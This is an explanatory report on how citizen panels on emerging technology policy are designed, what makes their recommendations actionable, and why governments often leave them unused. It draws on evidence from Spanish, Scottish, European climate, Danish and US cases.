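# Designing public deliberation that yields actionable recommendations on emerging technology policy

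## What citizen panels do and what counts as an actionable recommendation

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people who study a public question, discuss it and advise whoever has the power to decide it. Organisers usually pick members by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the wider population in traits such as age, gender and schooling. Political scientists call such a group a deliberative mini-public. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to Athenian democracy, but modern formats date from the 1970s and 1980s, and governments have adopted them faster since about 2010.

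*Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, covers close to 300 citizen panels. Just over half were local and 15% were national, and the most common subject was urban planning. A panel on a tram line advises a council that already has the power to make the decision, an advantage that panels on new technology often lack.

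### Polls, hearings and consultations

A pollster asks a large sample of people, one at a time, what they think, whether or not they have thought about the issue before. Public hearings and town hall meetings are open to anyone. According to OECD (2022), guidelines for officials, such meetings tend to attract people who already care about the issue, and they yield broad feedback rather than representative or well-informed judgement. They can still be held on a large scale. In early 2019, French local councils held more than 10,000 during the national debate that followed the "yellow vest" protests.

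In an open consultation, a government publishes a proposal and invites comments. Writing a good comment takes time and staff, so companies and campaign groups have an advantage over everyone else. Officials can also find the comments hard to process. They receive separate opinions, many from people who never had to respond to other commenters' views.

Panel members have to respond to one another. The same people spend days on one question, hear witnesses who disagree, and in most formats write a joint reply. But very few people take part, typically 15 to 100 according to the OECD guidelines. A panel's claim to speak for anyone else depends on how fair the lottery was and how long its members spent learning.

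### Four formats

In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of the same 2020 OECD study, Česnulaitytė grouped 289 processes commissioned by public authorities into twelve formats. The formats differ widely, as the averages for four of them show.

| Format | Members | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | Joint recommendations, by consensus |
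| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Under a week | Survey results before and after |

The assembly figures come from only six cases, and organisers use the names more loosely than the table suggests. British organisers in particular have called many events "citizens' assemblies" that were closer to juries in size and length, so Česnulaitytė moved five British and Canadian cases into the jury row. A panel's size and length are a better guide to what it could have done than its name.

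The consensus conference is the format with the closest ties to technology. The Danish Board of Technology, a publicly funded body that advised the Danish Parliament, developed it in 1987. Members spend a preparatory weekend learning the subject and deciding what to ask. At the conference, usually from a Friday to a Monday, they question a panel of scientists, practitioners and policy makers, then withdraw to write. On the last day they present their text to the experts and to politicians, with the press and public present. They normally have to reach consensus, and they mark the points on which everyone agreed. In 1999 fourteen Australians used the format to consider gene technology in food. They recommended a new Gene Technology Office to handle the labelling of modified foods, and a licence fee for the companies selling them.

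The commissioner of a citizens' jury, the body that orders and pays for it, sets the question. Ned Crosby, who devised the format in the United States in 1971, had 12 to 24 people meet for three to six days in a row. Canadian and Australian organisers later preferred groups of around 36 to 45 and spread the days over several weekends because they thought people learn better that way.

A citizens' assembly follows the same course but runs much longer, which leaves time to call more witnesses between sessions and read submissions from the public. British Columbia held the first in 2004 to design a new electoral system. Members vote on the final recommendations, and the published text often includes a minority report in which dissenters explain their positions.

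Unlike members of the other panels, participants in a deliberative poll write nothing together. Organisers survey a random sample, let the participants question experts and talk in moderated small groups, and then survey them again. In 2017 the South Korean government used a three-day version with 471 people to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The participants favoured resuming, and the government did so. The method worked because the choice was between two options that were already defined. It is much less useful when participants would need to invent an option themselves.

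### From remit to handover

Panels go through much the same stages, except that the deliberative poll replaces drafting with a second survey. The OECD guidelines put political commitment first. Before anyone is invited, someone with power over the issue should agree to take the panel's advice seriously. The commissioner and organisers then write the remit, which is the question the panel must answer and any limits on the answer.

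Selection by lot commonly has two rounds. Organisers first post invitations to random addresses, typically 10,000 to 20,000 in the Canadian and Australian practice that Česnulaitytė describes. They then draw the panel by lot from those who accept, balancing it to match the census. Many also pay members and cover childcare, since otherwise the panel would be mostly people who can give up a weekend without that support.

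Next, members learn about the issue from a briefing pack, experts, interest groups and people the decision would affect. They can ask for more evidence or another witness. Then they discuss the options, mostly in small groups with a trained facilitator who has no stake in the outcome, and weigh what each option would cost and whom it would hurt.

The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* treat members' final say over the wording of the recommendations as one test of a sound process. A process can easily fail this test, because an expert or organiser who tidies a clumsy sentence may also change what it commits anyone to. Voting practices vary. Panels usually aim for a rough consensus, meaning a proposal that a large share of the members can strongly support, and use a vote either as a step towards it or as a fallback when agreement fails.

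At the handover, the panel publishes its recommendations and presents them to the recipient, the body with power to act on them. If a different body commissioned the panel, the recipient may never have promised anything. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly*, a practitioners' guide, calls for the recipient to respond formally and publicly, with reasons for each recommendation it refuses.

Under the OECD study's good-practice principles, a panel needs at least four full days in person to give informed recommendations. The average jury or consensus conference meets for about that long.

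### What makes a recommendation actionable

An actionable recommendation specifies who should do what, precisely enough that others can later check whether it was done. Here are two invented sentences on the same subject.

Vague (invented): "Hospitals should use artificial intelligence safely and with proper human oversight."

An invented example of an actionable recommendation is "By 31 December 2028, the health ministry should require every public hospital that uses AI to read scans to publish each year how many of those scans a radiologist also read and how often the radiologist disagreed with the AI."

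Nobody could object to the first sentence, but nobody could show that a hospital had ignored it, because any hospital can say that its oversight is proper. With the second, a journalist or a former panel member can check in January 2029 whether the ministry has issued the requirement. The ministry can still choose the means, such as a regulation or a condition of funding. An actionable recommendation can still be unwise or unwelcome to its recipient.

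*Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* (Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska, 2025) is the fullest attempt to work out what people want from recommendations. It draws on 656 recommendations from nine Polish citizens' assemblies, interviews with officials, experts and interest groups who had taken part in them, and two focus groups, one of former members and one of residents who had never sat on an assembly. Several interviewees considered a recommendation more actionable, and more useful to the authority that had to carry it out, when it gave both a direction and the means of getting there. Interviewees who paid attention to checking whether recommendations were carried out worried that an authority would declare a loosely worded one fulfilled without doing what the assembly meant.

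What makes a recommendation precise depends on whether it proposes an action or a goal. An action must be clearly stated, along with what it applies to where that matters. One Polish recommendation was to insulate buildings to a stated class, but it didn't specify whether that meant public or private buildings, so the two researchers count it as imprecise. For a goal, they look for whom it concerns, the intended outcome and the deadline. A goal can therefore be actionable too, if someone could later tell whether the recipient had met it.

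In spring 2017, an assembly in the Polish city of Gdańsk made nine recommendations on air pollution, some more actionable than others. According to newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that promotes citizen panels, one was to ban burning coal in home furnaces within five years, so anyone could check in 2022 whether the ban was in place. The assembly also recommended support for poor households that burned coal, but newDemocracy's summary of this recommendation includes no sum or date, so even a token grant would satisfy it.

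It is not always easy to judge whether a recommendation is actionable. Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska tested their scheme by each coding the same 65 recommendations. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a local authority was the addressee, but only 75% on whether the wording was precise. They left verifiability out of the test because they considered it a matter of interpretation. They compare it to a scale in Poole and Elstub's *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis* (2025), which grades how easily one can tell whether a recipient has met a recommendation as easy, medium or impossible. "Actionable" seems best understood as the upper end of such a scale, and two careful readers will sometimes place the same recommendation differently.

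Professionals can be vague too. The Polish study cites research that found many recommendations from the UK Climate Change Committee, a standing body of professional advisers, also lacked elements that good policy advice should have.

### Why emerging technologies are a hard case

Each part of the definition (a named recipient, a stated action, a later check) is harder to satisfy when the subject is a new technology.

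A recommendation may lack an obvious recipient because much of the decision may lie outside government. Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010), an entry whose text dates from 2001, states that manufacturers and consumers make most technology decisions and parliaments make comparatively few. A panel may therefore conclude that something should be done but find that no public body is responsible for doing it. The Australian panel on gene technology responded to this problem by recommending a new office, though an existing body would still have to set it up.

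A panel will find it hard to recommend a specific action when experts disagree about the facts. The Danish Board deliberately picked contentious subjects and often brought in specialists who contradicted one another. Lay members cannot settle a scientific dispute in four days, and a panel that tries may end up asking only for "appropriate safeguards". In 2016, 48 residents of Wuppertal in Germany made a more specific request. After four days considering a proposed cable car, they told the city to carry out a thorough cost-benefit analysis and examine the funding options before deciding. Cable cars are hardly new, but a panel on an emerging technology can also say who should establish the missing facts, and before which decision.

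Timing is also a problem. People who agreed years ago to a website's use of their data could not have weighed its later use to train generative AI, which is one of the cases that lead Kyi and colleagues to doubt consent notices as a safeguard. A panel that meets early also can't weigh later uses of a technology, but if it waits, it may be too late to influence policy. According to Participedia, Danish Board reports often seemed to reach Parliament either years before it took up an issue or a few months after it had decided.

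A precise recommendation can become outdated. One of the Polish assemblies recommended a particular technology for household stoves in 2018, and by 2024 an interviewee of Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska thought the advice entirely obsolete. Naming the device made the recommendation easier to check but also made it go out of date sooner. For a fast-moving technology, it is probably safer to be exact about the recipient, the duty and the date, and less specific about the equipment.

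### Panels with other aims

Some panels aim to inform voters rather than direct a government. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a format from the US state of Oregon, about twenty people study an upcoming ballot measure and write a page of key facts and the best arguments on each side. In 2016, one such group spent four days on a corporate tax proposal, and the state sent the group's findings to every voter.

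Other organisers want to learn what people value and where they disagree. Before the 2015 Paris climate summit, about 10,000 people in many countries met on a single day, watched the same videos and voted on the same questions, so that negotiators could see what they thought. The Danish Board of Technology spent a third of its budget on public education, and its assessments often ended in a list of shared views, conflicts and options, with no recommendation. The Board also gives advice, and has written 300 policy briefs to the Danish Parliament, according to its *Policy Recommendations* page.

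A panel with only these aims should be judged by whether it achieves them, not by whether its output is actionable. For the Oregon group, the test is whether voters read the statement and understood the measure better as a result. For a map of values, it is whether the map fairly represents the people whose values it describes. The aim has to be public before the panel meets, because otherwise a commissioner who asked for recommendations and disliked them can say afterwards that the purpose was to start a conversation. The OECD evaluation guidelines guard against this by having evaluators judge a panel's impact against the mandate it was given.

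## Why recommendations go unused

A panel's advice can go unused for three reasons. It may be too vague to act on. It may be clear, but nobody with the power to act on it has a duty to consider it. Or the recipient may read and understand it but reject it. These cases look much alike from the outside because nothing changes in any of them.

The previous section compared an invented recommendation, that hospitals publish how often radiologists disagree with AI, with a vague version that gave the health ministry nothing definite to do. Even if the panel wrote the precise version, the ministry could leave the report unread without breaking any promise if a university had commissioned it. The ministry might also study the precise version and decide that the reporting would take too much of radiologists' time.

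Vague wording and the lack of a body to receive the recommendations are faults of design. Commissioners and organisers decide how much time members have and what help they get with drafting, and they can find out before inviting anyone whether a body with the relevant powers will consider the result. A government's refusal is harder to judge, because panels mostly advise, while the government is responsible for the budget and for everyone who was not on the panel. Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, accept that an authority may have sound reasons for not carrying out a proposal, but think it crucial that the authority explains them in public. Still, if a government refuses because of an objection the panel never heard, the organisers probably chose the wrong witnesses.

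### What happened to 571 proposals in Spain

Font and colleagues traced proposals from 39 participatory processes that local authorities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. These were mostly strategic planning exercises, advisory councils and participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend a set sum) rather than panels chosen by lot. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process, then used official records and 162 interviews to find out what the authority had done by 2014. They dropped cases on which informants contradicted one another, which left 571 proposals. Authorities had carried out 36% of these in full and 32% in part or in altered form, and had rejected or never carried out the other 32%.

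The researchers then fitted a statistical model to see which features of a proposal, a process or a town went with success. The model gives these chances for proposals of different kinds:

| Kind of proposal | Carried out in full | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and officials both fully in favour | 46% | 20% |
| Only one group, or neither, fully in favour | 17% | 50% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
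| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Fits existing practice | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing practice | 26% | 40% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | 21% |
| No outside funding | 31% | 36% |

Support inside the town hall was the strongest predictor of whether a proposal was acted on. This finding calls for some caution because the fieldwork took place three to seven years after the proposals, and officials may have misremembered favouring whatever their authority went on to do. The size and wealth of the town made no clear difference.

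Proposals from processes with facilitators, outside consultants and good information had a 45% chance of full implementation, compared with 24% where all three were missing. Font and colleagues' explanation is that an authority that pays for facilitators has probably already decided to take the results seriously, so the difference may not mean that better discussion produces more persuasive proposals.

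It is less clear whether the number of proposals matters. In the main model, longer lists did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of proposals became significant when the researchers left out participatory budgets, so making more recommendations may still reduce a panel's chances of having them used.

These figures also do not show that the proposals caused anything. *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes* (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, 2016) states that it makes no such claim, and the 2018 article adds that many successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without the residents' input.

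### Scotland's Climate Assembly

Scotland's Climate Assembly was asked how the country should change to tackle the climate emergency effectively and fairly, a much larger question than any Spanish town had. Its 106 members met online over seven weekends between November 2020 and March 2021 and made 81 recommendations. In the master's thesis *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, Einhauser (2025) compared each recommendation with government policy before and after the assembly.

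Of the 81 recommendations, 64 (79%) went further than existing policy, although any new element that would help the climate was enough to qualify. Einhauser could not show that any of the 81 had changed a government decision. For 62, the evidence pointed fairly clearly to no effect, and for the other 19 it was too thin or contradictory to tell.

Some recommendations were poorly drafted. One asked the government to publish clear guidelines on flexible working and to apply them when awarding contracts. Such guidelines already existed, with flexible working as a voluntary criterion. Members may have wanted to make it compulsory, but they didn't write that, so the government could point to the existing guidelines. Einhauser thought about a third of the recommendations needed more detail, or a direct reference to existing policy, before a reader could see what they would change.

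The Scottish Government also lacked the power to carry out 17 of the recommendations on its own and had only part of the power it needed for another 19, together 44% of the list. Some of Einhauser's interviewees suspected that ministers used this as an excuse, since they could have lobbied the UK government.

The government was legally required to reply, and in December 2021 it published a 162-page response. But it rarely rejected a recommendation outright. Officials seem to have looked for existing or planned policies that matched each one. The Scottish Parliament had created the assembly through an amendment to climate legislation, so the government had to commission a body it had not proposed. According to one interviewee, some civil servants in the responsible directorate wanted no involvement with it.

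Einhauser concluded that this weak support mattered much more than the drafting. That is plausible, but the conclusion rests on six interviews and two survey responses, none from the politicians or officials who handled the recommendations. Better evidence is that clearer recommendations fared no better. For example, the assembly asked for building regulations requiring all new homes to meet the Passivhaus energy standard or a Scottish equivalent, and Einhauser could not show that this had changed a decision either.

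### Six climate assemblies compared

The Scottish study belongs to a larger project at Leuphana University in Germany, whose results appear in Pfeffer's doctoral dissertation, *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026). Einhauser was one of eight co-authors of the comparative article (2025) at its centre, so the article's Scottish result is not independent of the Scottish study. The team examined 488 recommendations from climate assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the city-state of Berlin. They used 410 documents and interviews with or surveys of 76 experts to assess whether the government would have made the same decision at the same time if the assembly had never met.

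Only 51 recommendations, about one in ten, changed a decision. Of these, 48 came from France, where the president had promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter". Two came from Berlin and one from Austria. Germany, Scotland and the United Kingdom had none. The evidence was too uncertain to tell whether 62 other recommendations across the six cases had changed a decision.

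Pfeffer attributes the gap to political leadership and to how much power leaders handed over. Scotland's process was sophisticated but still did not succeed. Pfeffer's explanation fits, but France was the only success among the six cases, so it is hard to separate the effect of the president's promise from everything else that was unusual there, including the lawyers who helped members write their proposals.

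Nearly half of the 74 European climate assemblies that Griessler, Alonso Raposo and colleagues (2026) classified in *Citizen participation in climate politics* had no recipient with a duty to answer them. Five had no link to the authorities, and in 29 others, politicians said only that they might consider the results. In 32 cases the authorities agreed to respond and to explain any refusal, and in four they promised to treat recommendations with enough support in the assembly as binding.

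However, close links to policymaking do not guarantee that recommendations are used. Griessler and colleagues count the assemblies in Austria, Berlin and Germany as closely linked because politicians took part in some of their phases, yet Pfeffer's team found only three effects in total across these assemblies. The two sources disagree about the German assembly's link to policymaking, as Pfeffer's team describes it as a civil-society initiative with no institutional anchor. The government commissioned the Austrian assembly, but the conservatives in the governing coalition came to see it as a project of their Green partners and criticised it openly.

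Public bodies sometimes do not know how they used the advice they received. When Griessler and colleagues asked 64 European cities and regions how they had used the results of engaging citizens and other groups on climate policy, 30% did not know how to answer.

### Is vagueness the main cause?

Pfeffer's team asked experts on the French case why individual recommendations had failed or were weakened. They most often named opposition from interest groups, ministries and members of parliament. They also mentioned practical barriers, including vagueness, conflicts with the constitution or EU law, and ideas that were not new. Some said that members had heard too little from business, which made it easier for opponents to argue that the assembly had overlooked trade-offs. The assembly's design was therefore partly responsible for the opposition to its recommendations.

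But the studies probably understate the effect of vagueness. The French members had legal help, so their text was likely clearer than most. The Leuphana researchers did not count general principles because nobody could trace their effect, and Einhauser likewise excluded the Scottish assembly's 16 overall goals, so the data exclude the vaguest texts. In Spain, Font and colleagues did not measure how precise the wording was.

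Among the failures, the Leuphana team counted 284 recommendations that governments ignored or rejected and 211 that added little to existing or planned policy, with some in both groups because they had several parts. The first group combines advice that governments ignored with advice they refused after study, so the figures don't show how many refusals were informed. A vague recommendation can also easily end up in the second group, because a loose phrase will match almost any existing policy.

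This suggests a more limited role for vagueness, since precise drafting removes an excuse for inaction but does not make anyone want to act. A willing recipient can ask what the panel meant, but an unwilling one can claim that it has already complied, as the Polish interviewees feared, and so never has to defend a refusal. The Berlin government stated that it had taken up 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations fully or in part, while Pfeffer and colleagues could trace a change in policy to only two. Vague wording may also lose a panel its allies. One of Einhauser's interviewees believed that Scottish environmental groups held back because the recommendations were neither detailed nor radical enough.

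### What a high adoption rate can hide

The Spanish results suggest that the share of recommendations a government adopts can be a misleading measure of a panel's success. By the model's estimates, an authority would fully carry out 42% of proposals that fit existing practice, but 26% of those that challenge it. A panel could therefore look more successful by recommending what the authority already intends to do, even if the town would have done much the same without it.

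Panels sometimes recommend little more than existing policy, usually by accident. In six climate assemblies, 132 of the 488 recommendations (27%) were about as ambitious as what was already in place. One reason in Scotland was that members had heard little about what the government was already doing.

Even the recommendations that made a difference mostly reinforced what governments were already doing or planning. Pfeffer's team recorded 29 cases in which a recommendation added something substantial to an existing or planned measure, and 29 in which it strengthened or sped one up. In eight cases it introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered, and in seven it helped break a deadlock, for instance between ministries. The team found no case in which a recommendation reversed a government's position or stopped a plan.

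Organisers face the same trade-off when they decide how much a panel may discuss. *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* (2024), an earlier article by Pfeffer, draws on interviews with 14 people who had organised, commissioned, studied or advised such assemblies. A narrow agenda that fits policymakers' needs improves the chances of adoption but may change little. An open agenda lets members challenge established policy, but their recommendations may be vague or go unused. Members of Finland's assembly, who were asked only to appraise 14 government proposals, were reportedly less ambitious than those elsewhere.

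A low adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean that a panel was bold. More than half of Scotland's "more ambitious" recommendations overlapped with existing government policies, yet Einhauser could not demonstrate that they had achieved anything. An adoption rate means little unless one also knows how much change the panel asked the recipient to make.

### From town halls and climate to technology

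None of these studies is about emerging technology, so their percentages should not be applied to it. The Spanish proposals were often small, such as paving a section of road, and the six climate assemblies were all in western Europe. The general finding that recipients act most readily on advice they already like probably still applies, because it isn't specific to roads or climate policy.

The finding on cost needs more adjustment because Font and colleagues measured what a proposal would cost the municipality. A rule that makes companies test a new product or publish the results may cost the treasury very little and the companies a great deal. A technology panel should therefore worry less about the public budget and more about organised opposition, the obstacle that came up most often in France.

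A technology panel may have an easier time than a climate panel in one respect. Climate policy already includes many targets and strategies that a recommendation can accidentally repeat. A new technology has less policy to duplicate, and officials may not yet have firm views to defend. This gives some reason for optimism about early panels, though these studies did not test it.

Delay is likely to do more damage when recommendations concern emerging technology. The Spanish researchers allowed at least three years for authorities to act, and the Leuphana team followed its cases for roughly one to three years. A road still needs paving after that long, but advice on a fast-moving technology may be obsolete by then, as the Polish recommendation on stoves was.

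The Spanish processes and technology panels differ most in who receives the advice. The Spanish town halls had organised the processes themselves and could build a footpath that residents asked for. Organisers of a technology panel often have to find a recipient for the advice before they write the question.

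## Finding a body that will use the advice

It is better to choose the recipient of the advice before the topic, and the commissioner too if that is a different body. An organiser who picks the topic first has already settled much of what the recipient would care about, such as how broad the question is and when the answer will arrive. The history of the consensus conference gives some idea of how much this matters. The Danish Board of Technology held its conferences for the parliament that had created and funded it. When American universities and non-profit groups copied the method in 1997 and 2008, no public body had agreed to consider the results.

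### From topic to Parliament in Denmark

*Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) traces the format to the US National Institutes of Health, which in 1977 began gathering experts to settle disputes about medical practice, the first over breast cancer screening. The Danish Board replaced the experts with lay people and extended the method to technology in general.

Each year the Board asked members of Parliament, organisations, companies and citizens for topics. It received 172 suggestions for the 2002 programme, according to Participedia. The Board's governors, most of them nominated by trade unions, employers, local authorities and similar bodies, cut the list to 20. Staff wrote two pages on each topic, covering what others were already doing and whether the Board's methods would help. The governors then chose six or seven, and staff drew up a plan for each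 project stating whom the Board wanted to reach and what effect it expected.

The encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences* says that members of Parliament could also ask for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue. They probably did so rarely, since Parliament did not usually initiate the Board's projects, according to Participedia.

The Open University's *The consensus conference concept* treats the lay members' control of the agenda as critical. The members chose both the questions and the experts. Blok found in *Experts on public trial* (2007), a study of a Danish conference on environmental economics, that the questioning could be uncomfortable for the experts. Experts could correct technical errors in the lay members' report but could not change its conclusions.

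The Board sent every report to Parliament and the press, and tried to arrange meetings with the relevant parliamentary committees, but few members of Parliament came. The Board also paid for local debates and study material, so that a topic could reach politicians through their voters.

EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from a network of European bodies that advise parliaments on technology, describes how the Board sorted its audiences. While a project was still running, staff tried to work directly with those who needed to know the results. Those for whom the results were merely nice to know got newsletters, workshops and press coverage. A body meant to use a panel's advice clearly belongs in the first group, but organisers treat it as part of the second if its staff hear of the panel only when the report arrives.

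### What Parliament did after the conferences

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament was considering a biotechnology research programme worth 500 million kroner, and it decided that the programme could not fund the genetic manipulation of animals. The parliamentary records contain little evidence that the panel caused this decision.

The restriction appears in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), a report dated 7 May by the science committee of the Folketing, the Danish Parliament. The committee ruled out support for experiments that genetically manipulate humans and higher animals, and allowed work on higher animals only at the level of cells. It did not mention the lay conference.

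Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987) records the final debate on the proposal two weeks later. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, welcomed the restriction and attributed it partly to members having had time to discuss the programme. She described public meetings across the country where the thought of "fantasy animals" had terrified people. Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists, who opposed the programme, did cite the conference, which she said the Board had just held. She said the participants disagreed about gene technology but shared the same doubts, which she took as a reason to hold a wider public debate before spending any money.

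The conference cannot have shaped the committee's wording if it took place after 7 May. If it took place shortly before, it may have added to a worry that many politicians already had. They had been cautious for some time. Toft (1996) recounts in *Denmark* that a 1986 law, passed after a heated public debate, virtually banned the release of genetically modified organisms.

Parliament showed interest in the Board's work that spring by funding more of it. The committee's amendments gave the Board 3 million kroner to administer in 1987 for public information and technology assessment, and 6 million in 1988. But Parliament may not have wanted advice. According to Toft, it funded an information campaign because legislation alone could not establish public trust.

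In 1989 the Board held a conference on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill microbes and insects in food. Parliament then adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark kept to it. This sequence doesn't show what Parliament would have decided without the panel. To credit the panel, we would want to know what the government had planned before the conference, or find politicians who changed their position after reading the report.

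Other claims of influence are a little more specific. Participedia reports that after one conference took a strong stand against blood tests for job applicants, Parliament discussed the subject and banned employers from requiring the tests in 1992, "partly due to" the conference. Guston, citing earlier research, mentions legislation that came out of a 1989 conference on the human genome.

For some conferences, even a record of what followed is missing. In March 1999, fourteen people considered genetically modified food at a Danish consensus conference. They preferred strict regulation to a ban, and wanted more public research money so that regulators would know as much as the manufacturers. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) has no information on what became of this advice.

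### What members of Parliament thought of the conferences

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) studied the conferences' influence through the people who received their reports. Joss surveyed members of the Danish Parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and polled a representative sample of the public on whether they had heard of the conferences. The study covered thirteen conferences, according to Guston, and examined whether the reports had led to laws or guidelines and whether politicians had found them useful in party discussions and parliamentary debates.

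Participedia gives figures from an unnamed European study of the same question, probably Joss's. Three quarters of members of Parliament knew about the conferences, and about half of these had attended one. But only 13% of those who knew about them, or about one in ten of all members surveyed, thought the conferences sometimes led to discussions, debates or initiatives in Parliament.

Most organisers today would be very pleased with the attendance figure, which makes the 13% more sobering. Both figures are rough. Politicians who answer a postal survey about lay conferences are probably more interested in them than those who don't. But politicians may also pick up an idea from a colleague or a newspaper without knowing that it started with a panel. Guston views Joss's results more favourably and cites them as evidence that the conferences influenced party and parliamentary debate. A few conferences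 may have mattered a good deal while most did not.

Joss concluded that lay participation should help elected institutions assess technology, rather than replace their judgement, and that it is more likely to be effective where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. Organisers seeking a ministry's support can easily overlook civil society, but an environmental group or trade union that takes up a recommendation can keep raising it long after the panel ends.

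### How the Board lost its statutory status

Parliament set up the Board in 1986 as a temporary body and made it a public, independent institution through a 1995 act. It held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. According to Participedia, the government dissolved it in 2011. EPTA dates the formal abolition to 20 June 2012, when a new private foundation took over the Board's work and name.

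The foundation has to earn its income from clients such as municipalities, government agencies and EU institutions. It expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner a year, compared with the annual public subsidy of about 13 million that the Board received around 2001. It also planned rules to keep projects independent of the clients paying for them, which had been a less pressing concern under state funding.

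EPTA links the change to "block politics", a sharp left-right division that had reduced cooperation in Parliament and, with it, demand for independent assessments. Members had once requested parliamentary hearings more and more often, but requests had fallen remarkably over about five years. EPTA is the Board's own professional network, and a government trying to save money might have explained the change differently. But there were earlier signs of uneven support. Participedia noted around 2001 that liberals in Parliament valued the Board's work more than conservatives did.

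Even the best-established link between panels and a parliament therefore depended on politicians continuing to want it. An organiser can prepare for a change of government by seeking support from more than one party and more than one office, which is especially worthwhile when the advice will arrive after an election.

### The 1997 panel on telecommunications

Organisers outside Denmark often had to rely on other institutions' links to policymakers. Guston describes how the Rathenau Institute, which assesses technology for the Dutch parliament, passed on the results of the first Dutch conference, although parliament had not requested the conference. In Britain, a government research council sponsored a conference through the Science Museum in London, and the director of Parliament's science office sat on the steering committee.

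The organisers of the first US consensus conference had no such institution to turn to, because Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment 18 months earlier. The sponsors included an education programme at Tufts University, the magazine *Technology Review*, the National Science Foundation and the Loka Institute, a non-profit group that promotes public participation in science. The budget was about $64,000. The organisers chose telecommunications from several topics because they thought it would interest the media most, although they also knew that federal regulators were working on rules for universal Internet access.

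Fifteen people from the Boston area spent two weekends preparing and chose four sub-topics: access to the Internet, lifelong education, rules on content and standards, and how to govern the new technologies. From 2 to 4 April 1997 they heard 16 experts at Tufts and wrote a four-page statement. They called for privacy protection online, compulsory community involvement in telecommunications policy, and a share of high-tech companies' earnings for communities and non-profit organisations, according to a text by Richard Sclove of the Loka Institute, published by the development research institute IIED.

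The organisers could not afford an evaluation, so Guston volunteered a graduate class to do one. Seven to nine months after the event, the students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the 15 panel members and nearly all the experts and steering committee. They asked whether the event had affected public decisions or policy makers' thinking, and what the experts, organisers and lay members had learned.

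None of the interviewees could name a law, budget, regulation or other public decision that the panel had changed. They agreed on this more widely than on anything else. One member of the steering committee had not expected the panel to change any decisions and called it an experiment. Another said that the organisers were more interested in whether the method would work and what the participants would learn. The panel members had heard about upcoming legislation but decided to discuss other things.

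Interviewees from government found the topic too broad and the timing wrong. Congress had rewritten telecommunications law in 1996, and the remaining decisions were about regulatory details, which a general statement could not help with. The panel's freedom to set its own agenda, which Danish organisers valued, had led it away from the decisions that anyone was about to make.

The panel's links to government were also weak. One steering committee member worked for Ed Markey, a congressman who had chaired the telecommunications subcommittee until his party lost control of Congress. Another handled congressional relations for a federal telecommunications agency but did not make its decisions. The organisers had tried and failed to involve the head of that agency, the chair of a House technology subcommittee and Vice President Al Gore. Three congressional staff members from two offices told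 the interviewers they had received the final report, but none reported passing it on beyond their own office. A former student of the Tufts programme hand-delivered the panel's statement to Gore's office.

One member of the steering committee blamed politicians, who "don't really care what people think". Guston noticed that this belief can be self-fulfilling, since organisers who hold it have little reason to produce advice politicians could use. Others blamed thin media coverage. A record snowstorm had kept a *New York Times* reporter away, but more coverage would not have made the statement more relevant to the regulators' pending decisions.

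The panel did raise some interest in holding others. A steering committee member briefed three government agencies, and a White House environmental council asked about planning its own panel. Two foundations also showed interest, though neither project received funding.

All 14 panel members who gave interviews said they would very likely take part again. Twelve thought such panels could help rebuild trust between citizens and government, though some said only if the government listened. Only four felt better able to influence public policy. Guston did not object to a trial run, but thought that continuing to hold panels without working on their impact would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

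### The 2008 forum on human enhancement

Eleven years later Guston was directing the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. The National Science Foundation funded the centre, which organised a much larger panel with colleagues at North Carolina State University. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how 74 people at six universities, from New Hampshire to California, spent March 2008 considering technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as brain implants. (A brochure from the organisers, quoted in Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*, gives the number as 86.)

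Each group met for a weekend at the start of the month and another at the end. In between, all six groups joined nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts. Participants read a 61-page briefing and received $500 each. The groups then wrote six separate reports, and nobody tried to merge them.

All six groups were concerned about whether regulation would be effective and wanted programmes to keep the public informed. Five wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people, and five wanted careful monitoring and international safety standards. Four recommended giving ethicists a formal role in decisions. Some groups proposed a new regulatory agency, while others wanted to strengthen the existing Food and Drug Administration. A body receiving these recommendations would have had to choose between the two options without knowing which the participants as a whole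 preferred.

The forum went well as a learning exercise. The average score on six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3, and the share of participants with no opinion on the balance of risks and benefits fell from 55% to 3%. About 90% agreed that their group's report reflected their own preferences.

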